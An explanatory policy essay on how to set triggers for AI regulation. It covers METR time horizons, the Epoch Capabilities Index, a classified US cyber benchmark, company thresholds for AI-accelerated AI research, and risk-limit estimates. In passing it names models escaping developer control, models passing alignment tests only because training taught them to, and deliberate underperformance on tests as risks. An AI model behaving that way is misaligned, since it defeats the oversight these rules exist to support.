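An interval that wide is a serious problem for a trigger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) said that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cybersecurity. At the software rate, going from 6 hours to 98 takes about 28 months, so the model might already have passed a line set at 20 hours, or it might be a year away from reaching it.

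Because the two rates differ, a time horizon measured on one skill can't be used for every skill. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a five-month doubling time by about 28. A line on software tasks that gave enough warning of hacking ability at the start of that period would give it far too late by the end.

Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive to make. One proposal would halt AI development at a time horizon of two months. Measuring that directly would require paying skilled people to work on the same tasks for months.

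### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing between new models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models over longer periods. The index included 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

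The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which exam was harder, and the examiner can then place everyone on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats models as the students. For each model and benchmark it uses the formula:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

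C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. When a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

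Epoch's software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. It then sets the scale so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Each of the other models gets an average estimate and a 90 percent credible interval, the range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing its true value.

Claude Fable 5.2 held the record score in November 2026, at 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. If a later model had an estimate of 203 and an interval from 199 to 207, the top of the interval would trigger a rule with a line at 205, but the estimate wouldn't. A drafter who worries most about missing models the rule should catch should use the top of the interval.

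Some of the index's other features make it awkward to write into a law:

- The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI warns that a value means nothing by itself and that it may revisit the two reference models. A safer clause would define the line by its distance from named models. A line of 205, for example, is 2.75 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A model's score can change when the model hasn't. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by November its score was 169. New data can move old scores, and so can a new method, such as the one that Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced to get better estimates of uncertainty. With a line at 168, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it while sitting on the shelf.
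- Some models have no score. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that did almost perfectly on nearly everything might not qualify. A rule should say what happens then, and the cautious answer is to treat the model as over the line.

Small technical choices also affect capability scores. The formula can never produce exactly 100 percent, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 percent taken alone implies a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent implies 46. Scores on other benchmarks make the final estimate less extreme, but the choice of 99.9 percent still affects it, according to the title of a November post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

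Epoch built the ECI to follow trends, and a research group should improve its methods when it can, so none of this makes the ECI a bad index. A law that relies on the index should specify a fixed version of the data and code, and who may replace that version.

### How an average hides a dangerous ability

Suppose two models take four tests, in biology, hacking, persuasion and mathematics. One scores 60 on all four. The other scores 95 in biology, 50 in hacking, 50 in persuasion and 45 in mathematics. Both average 60, so any line set on the average score will catch both or neither, even though the second might be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

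Adding more tests makes this worse. If a model's score on one test jumps from 20 to 95, its average over four tests rises by almost 19 points, but its average over 41 tests rises by less than 2. The ECI gives more weight to the more informative benchmarks, but it still reduces each model to one number. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

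Ordinary frontier models show a milder version of the same pattern. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A rule triggered by an overall score of 165 would have covered Astra but not Fable 5.1. If the drafter was concerned about AI that writes malicious software, the rule would probably have covered the wrong model.

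The obvious fix is to set a separate line for each dangerous ability and trigger the rule when a model crosses any of them. This produces more false alarms. If each of four tests wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models, and the errors are independent, together they flag about 19 percent. The drafter can raise each line slightly or keep the burden of the first response low.

A general index is still useful because separate tests can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. A large jump in the ECI is a good reason to look for new abilities, even if nobody can yet say which ones, but a much weaker reason to stop a model's release. For hacking, Epoch publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

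### The US government's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases its line on models' advanced cyber capabilities alone. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several departments must develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

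A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It can also work with the government to select those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or permit.

So the order has a measure and someone to apply it, but the line is secret and the action it triggers is voluntary. In practice, that action may not be fully voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that in the two months after the order, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export-control order, and OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She suspects that companies cooperate because refusing would leave them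 worse off.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The NSA's deputy director also didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

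Later that month the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders still can't tell whether Astra crossed the line, or what happened if it did.

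The order's test of hacking ability measures something much closer to the harm than training compute, and strength in mathematics can't raise the score of a model that is poor at hacking. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking could stay below the line however dangerous it was.

### The proposal for 25 percent at ECI 205

In November 2026, ptd, a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposed a public threshold on the ECI, a general index of AI capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls on AI companies to commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach an ECI of 205, and more after that.

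The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, even at the lower end. The 205 comes from comparing the damage caused by two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack had an ECI of 169, and ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points of ECI.

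With $4.5 billion for the hack, Chernobyl was about 156 times as costly. That is about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and 169 plus 36 is 205. The answer depends much more on some of these assumptions than on others:

| Assumption | Resulting line |
|---|---|
| As above: a $4.5 billion hack, and danger doubles every 5 points | 205 |
| The hack cost $3 billion | 208 |
| The hack cost $6 billion | 203 |
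| Danger doubles every 3 points | 191 |
| Danger doubles every 10 points | 242 |

The doubling rule matters a great deal, unlike the cost of the hack, and it has the weakest support. It comes from Epoch AI's remark that, when the ECI was launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model that can do tasks twice as long won't necessarily cause twice as much damage, and ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. One hack is also a poor guide to what a model makes possible, because the damage depends on the attackers and the victim's defenses.

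The timing is also tight. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best ECI score was growing by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would rise from 174 to 205 in a little over two years, or in just over one if growth doubled. ptd cites an estimate that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything at an ECI of about 210, which would come about four months after 205 at the slower rate. Companies would need to start moving compute to safety work well before 205 for that work to be of much use by then.

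ptd concedes that 25 percent is far too little for that moment. The hope is that companies might actually agree to it, and that a modest commitment with a definite condition would set a precedent for stronger ones. That is a reasonable argument for having some public number. It gives no particular reason to choose 205, and a company that signed up would also need to agree on what counts as safety research. Otherwise it could meet the target by relabelling work it was already doing.

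### Lines described in words

METR found that most AI companies describe their capability thresholds in words. Suppose OpenAI applies its standard of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a trial in which 25 percent of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 40 percent complete it with one. The model has clearly helped, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether an increase of 15 percentage points is "meaningful". The company usually makes that judgement about its own product, and it has a strong reason to decide that the increase isn't meaningful.

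A company can reasonably prefer to describe a threshold in words rather than set a number. Tests go out of date quickly, and a company that promised to act at 80 percent on an old test might have to hold back a harmless model, or might release a dangerous one. A description lets evaluators use new evidence. The company can keep most of that flexibility by adding a number that triggers only a review. For example, if the difference between the two groups of novices were more than 10 points, the company would have to publish its reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold.

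### Secret lines and public ones

The strongest reason for keeping the tests secret is that developers can't train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a test they have never seen. Publishing hacking tasks can also be dangerous, since a realistic one may show how to attack a real system. Foreign governments would also be interested in a list of what the NSA considers alarming.

Those arguments apply mainly to the test questions rather than the line. Candidates in a school exam can know the pass mark without having seen the questions. Similarly, a developer that knows the line is 50 percent but doesn't have the tasks can do little with that number except build a less capable model, which might be what the government wants.

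Hiding the line creates considerable problems. A developer can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, so it can't plan the security work or the delay. Officials could move the line to favour one company or punish another, or raise it whenever a popular model came close, and nobody outside would know. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and outsiders can't verify the order's line at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on trust in institutions when people could ask for verifiable evidence.

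De Mooy proposes a compromise long used in export control. For decades the US government has published simple thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish a compute or capability threshold so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the detailed hacking tests secret.

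This would fix most of the problem, but the decision after the review would still depend on a result that the public can't see. An inspector with security clearance could check that result. The NSA would record the line and the version of the test before each review, and the inspector would later confirm that the agency had applied the same standard to every company. The government could then publish how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the line, without revealing the test's tasks.

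## A worked case, AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose a drafter wants a rule that takes effect when AI makes AI research much faster. Faster research shortens the warning that every other trigger gives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help.

Outsiders would see very little sign that AI was speeding up a company's research until late, because nobody gets hurt when that happens and the company may not have released the models that do the work. The drafter could base the rule's trigger on things the company can count, such as the share of code that AI writes, the staff time each experiment takes or the number of models it releases in a year. The alternative is a single estimate of how many times faster research has become.

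### What code and staff surveys can show

Code is easy to count. In July METR (2026) noted Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had increased the code its staff merged (added to the company's shared software) eightfold. Staff put their own productivity gain at about four times. METR thought both figures were hard to turn into a speed-up of research, and a simple formula shows why:

> research speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

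Here s is the share of a researcher's time spent coding, and k is how many times faster AI makes the coding. If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times faster, research becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

The formula assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so code output couldn't more than double either. Anthropic's rose eightfold, so something else must have changed. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that each researcher's output has plausibly more than doubled. His argument depends on researchers spending their time where it helps most, so that little of the extra code is wasted. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) separated speed from value in its survey of AI users for a similar reason, since people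 with a fast assistant may take on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

Asking staff is no more reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's estimate for the company as a whole was about two. A rule with a threshold of five would have been triggered by the staff's answers but not by METR's estimate.

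Counting releases would have missed much of the change, because three models that Anthropic had finished training since July were still unreleased when METR reported. All these counts are easy to collect, and a sudden jump in one is a good reason to look more closely, but none of them can replace a measurement of the speed-up.

### OpenAI's "Critical" line

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists. The lagging indicator is a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level of risk.

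A critique published in June 2026 argues that both indicators come too late. It estimates that if "several months" means six, the company would have made roughly three years of ordinary progress before the lagging indicator fired. Six months at five times the normal pace is actually two and a half years of progress, and if "several" means three, it is only 15 months. But the critic also assumes that research reaches the faster pace overnight. If it sped up steadily over a year instead, the company would make another two and a half years of progress before the six months began, so the critic's figure is more likely too low than too high.

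At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, models gain 35 points in two and a half years. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points. A company's models could therefore improve by more than that gap while it waited to confirm that research had sped up.

The leading indicator should trigger earlier, but it misses a good deal of danger. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI did all of it. OpenAI's leading indicator has the same gap, because an AI system that is mediocre at science but can assist researchers around the clock could double the pace of research without meeting it.

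The critic also complains that nobody could measure either indicator. OpenAI doesn't name a test for a superhuman scientist or define how large an improvement counts as a generation. The critic adds that even a fivefold speed-up might be impossible to distinguish from measurement error, and cites an Epoch estimate of how long the compute needed to reach a given ability takes to halve, which has a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

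That last point goes too far. If evaluators measured the old and new rates that imprecisely, and the errors were independent, a true fivefold speed-up would appear as a value between about 2.2 and 11. They could easily distinguish it from no speed-up, but not from a threefold one. A high threshold is easier to measure than a low one, but by the time a company reaches it, there may be little time left to act.

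Two weaknesses are unrelated to measurement. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. The critic also found that outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI would be deciding alone whether to halt its own work.

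### Halting at a two-month time horizon

The critic would replace both indicators with one number. Development would halt when an independent body found that a model's METR time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, had passed two months. A good researcher without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critic concedes that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary and might still be too permissive.

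This proposal has a real advantage, which is that it sets a level instead of a rate. Nobody has to agree on how fast research used to be. The difficulty is finding out when a model reaches the level. Two months of work is about 333 hours, and the dates below start from METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and its margin of error:

| Time horizon in February 2026 | Line crossed if it doubles every 3.5 months | Line crossed if it doubles every 7 months |
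|---|---|---|
| 98 hours (top of the range) | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 14.5 hours (METR's estimate) | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 6 hours (bottom of the range) | October 2027 | July 2029 |

The critic used the faster rate and hoped for roughly two years to prepare. METR's central estimate, counted in working hours, gives about one year from the date of the critique. The estimate also changed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave METR's April figure for the same model as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.

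Better tests could narrow the range, but the line might still be in the wrong place. METR's tasks are well defined and easy to mark, and much real research is neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on OpenAI's internal use of AI and found that the length of real tasks its models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This suggests that a model could cross the two-month line on tests while still being a fairly poor researcher, which would make the halt a false alarm.

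### Anthropic's line

Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. The company can count either an observed or an expected speed-up. Counting expected speed-ups removes much of the delay that undermines OpenAI's lagging indicator, but it makes the trigger depend on a forecast by the company that the rule is supposed to restrain.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied the line in November 2026. In an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the line. On 9 November, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it didn't consider this model to have met the line, but was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment, it announced that the company had met the line, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

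Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Drafters still have to specify whether a clause applies to models or companies, because Anthropic was below the line under a rule about models but above it under a rule about companies.

The announcement didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training, because the company had dropped that promise in February. But the prospectus gave the statement some legal weight, since US securities law holds companies liable for misleading investors in such a document.

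### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders had some basis for judging Anthropic's position because the company had let METR examine its research. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, code counts and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

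METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its clearest evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

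A line at two falls inside that interval, so observed progress alone couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it, even with this unusually good access. The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't produced it, and Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Taking 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which is below the line. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the line.

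METR found no strong bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. This finding supports Anthropic's decision to count expected progress. If the pace is already near the threshold and nothing obvious is holding it back, waiting for a narrower interval would use up time the company may need for protective work.

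The public can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement, which said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

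His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could bring on the danger the line is meant to catch. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator. Outside access had already corrected the record once, when METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment.

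### Faster than what?

METR's factor depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had already begun to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Compared with the years before that, Anthropic's recent pace would be about 3.6 times as fast (1.9 × 1.9). This figure is rough because Epoch tracked the best model from any company, while METR tracked only Anthropic's models.

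A baseline that moves forward each year causes a different problem. If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for another year, comparing that year with the one before would show no acceleration. The clause should therefore give fixed dates for the baseline.

The list of models and the choice of test also affect the answer. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 mainly by including models that the company hadn't released. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of capability and found acceleration in all but the one based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

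### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a measure from an earlier stage of development, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The measure, called loss, is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, falling to about 0.76 by the time a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

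METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI's figure of seven and Anthropic's figure of two don't establish that OpenAI's research had sped up more. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A baseline that includes those years is very slow, so almost any later improvement looks large. Models became far more capable during the same period, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A trigger based on loss alone would have missed the acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024.

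The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI credits the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A rule about AI speeding up AI research couldn't rely on this curve without other evidence of what caused the faster fall.

More promisingly, OpenAI wants developers to agree on levels of loss that none will go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. It expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Like the two-month time horizon, such a limit needs no baseline. Developers would need a common test, because losses on different text, or on text split into different tokens, aren't comparable. Microsoft has shown that a common test is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, where it scored 0.819. But nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and OpenAI expects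 small improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum.

### A waiting period after each new model

One of Amodei's proposals for US legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that a developer with a much stronger new model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The trigger is the new model's arrival, an event whose date the developer knows, so nobody has to estimate a speed-up. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

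Researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, so the wait would delay progress by less than its full length. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. A 90-day wait then loses as much progress as researchers would make in 45 days without AI, or in about three weeks with the older model. Evaluators get three months to examine the new model before it influences its successor. Because the wait would slow AI progress only slightly, it is a poor substitute for a halt if research is already dangerously fast.

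Someone still has to decide which models count as much stronger. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models within about four months. If each had started a 90-day wait, its researchers could have begun using the first only around the time the third was finished. If only large improvements counted, a company could avoid the rule by making many small ones. A drafter can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, not with its immediate predecessor. If the threshold were 5 points on a capability index, two successive gains of 3 points would then start a wait.

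The clause also has to specify when the clock starts, since researchers may be able to use a model before its training is finished. Checking compliance means finding out which models a company's staff and automated systems are using. This is simpler than estimating a speed-up but still requires access to internal records. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', but Mowshowitz reports that they have so far given less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

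## Setting a line on estimated risk

A model can be very good at hacking and still do little damage if few criminals can get hold of it and its safeguards work. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, so it accounts for access and safeguards, which a capability score does not measure.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a typical form of risk threshold: a model must not add more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals will use AI to cause X dollars of damage. The limit applies to the increase because criminals were breaking into networks before they had AI. The increase is in percentage points because relative figures mislead. For example, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

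### Building an estimate

Suppose X is $1 billion, Y is 1 percentage point, and the rule covers the first year after a model's release. An analyst starts with a scenario, such as a gang using the model to shut down a large company, and splits it into steps that must all happen. Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
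|---|---|---|---|
| A gang attempts a major attack with the model | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| It gets past the model's safeguards | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
| The attack succeeds, and would have failed without the model | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| **All four** | **0.002%** | **0.18%** | **14.6%** |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.18 percent, well under the limit of 1 percent. Without any safeguards, the second step would be certain and the risk would rise fivefold to 0.9 percent.

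The estimate therefore depends on the safeguards working as the analyst believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests) and revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. Any estimate from those months that relied on that classifier would have been too low.

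Each best guess in the table could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the errors multiply to 3^4, or 81, so the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 7 or as low as about 1 in 45,000. Errors often do go in the same direction, because an analyst who underestimates the model will probably also underestimate how many gangs want it, how easily they can get past its safeguards and how much it helps them.

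If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range shrinks to a factor of about 9 in either direction (3^√4). The risk then lies between 0.02 and 1.6 percent, so the analyst still can't say whether the model is over the limit. Giving each step to a different assessor can make the errors more independent, though Koessler and colleagues suggest this mainly to make it harder for a company to steer the result.

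### The case for and against

Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they concern what people care about. A threshold on compute or capability can cover a harmless model or miss a mediocre one that many criminals use.

Risk estimates also let a developer compare different dangers. If a billion-dollar attack would cost $3 billion on average, the best guess of 0.18 percent implies expected damage of $5.4 million a year. If the same model is almost certain to cause $50 million of small frauds, the developer should probably work on fraud first. It couldn't learn this by comparing a hacking score with a fraud score. But at the top of the range, the expected damage from the large attack is $437 million, and the developer should probably work on that first.

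Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The company still has a reason to estimate the risk as low. A risk limit also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a developer can switch to better or cheaper ones without waiting for a new rule.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Past accidents are too few to be much help, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the objection more strongly about the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk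 even for the next few months.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of most claims of technological catastrophe, recommends examining the path to disaster and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. Drafters should follow this advice and require the developer to publish its whole table, because a reader can dispute a 20 percent chance of getting past the safeguards much more easily than a figure of 0.18 percent given alone.

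The clause also has to specify what counts towards the risk, including the period it covers and the baseline it is measured against. A 12-month limit suits a company's annual planning, but it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build. If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, each meets the limit of 1, but together they add 9 points. And if each developer counts its rivals' models as part of the existing risk, it can use their recklessness to justify its own.

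### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have used risk limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by flying a single aircraft, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate from a chain of steps, much as in the table above, but they can test many of the parts separately and measure how often each one fails.

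Under British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

The two nuclear lines are a factor of 100 apart, so they are useful only if the estimates are reasonably good. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 is in the middle zone. If it could be wrong by a factor of 81 either way, the true risk could be in any of the three zones.

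Even with good data, people still have to decide how much risk to accept. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity, but AI has no such obvious point of comparison. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

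The level also depends on how many dangers the limit covers. US regulators used to set three separate limits for rocket launches, each 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A drafter who splits AI risk into cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should similarly make each limit stricter than a single limit covering all three.

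Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these limits with AI developers and other experts at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD and UK AI Security Institute's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants thought the limits would be hard to copy because frontier AI is new and keeps changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in many ways. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

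The reply is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't make today's estimates reliable enough to use. US regulators were working on their nuclear safety goals in 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial plant opened. A reactor also keeps roughly the same design for decades, while AI developers release more powerful models to millions of users every few months.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

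California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended that federal law follow this definition.

SB 53 gives a number for the size of the harm (X in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's terms) but describes its probability (Y) only as "material". A 14.6 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack is surely material, but people could reasonably disagree about 0.18 percent. This vagueness matters less in SB 53 than it would in a rule for stopping a model, because the definition mostly determines which dangers a developer's safety framework must address.

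The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the line.

Some researchers have adopted these figures too. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of how AI might enable a major terrorist attack, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that his group defined such an attack by 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage because some AI laws already used those thresholds. A shared definition makes laws and studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that 50 is the right number.

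### Proving imminent harm to a court

Anthropic used the same figures for a much harder task in a draft federal bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

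In June, Anthropic had wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That standard can cover harm that is years away, which a standard of imminent risk would exclude.

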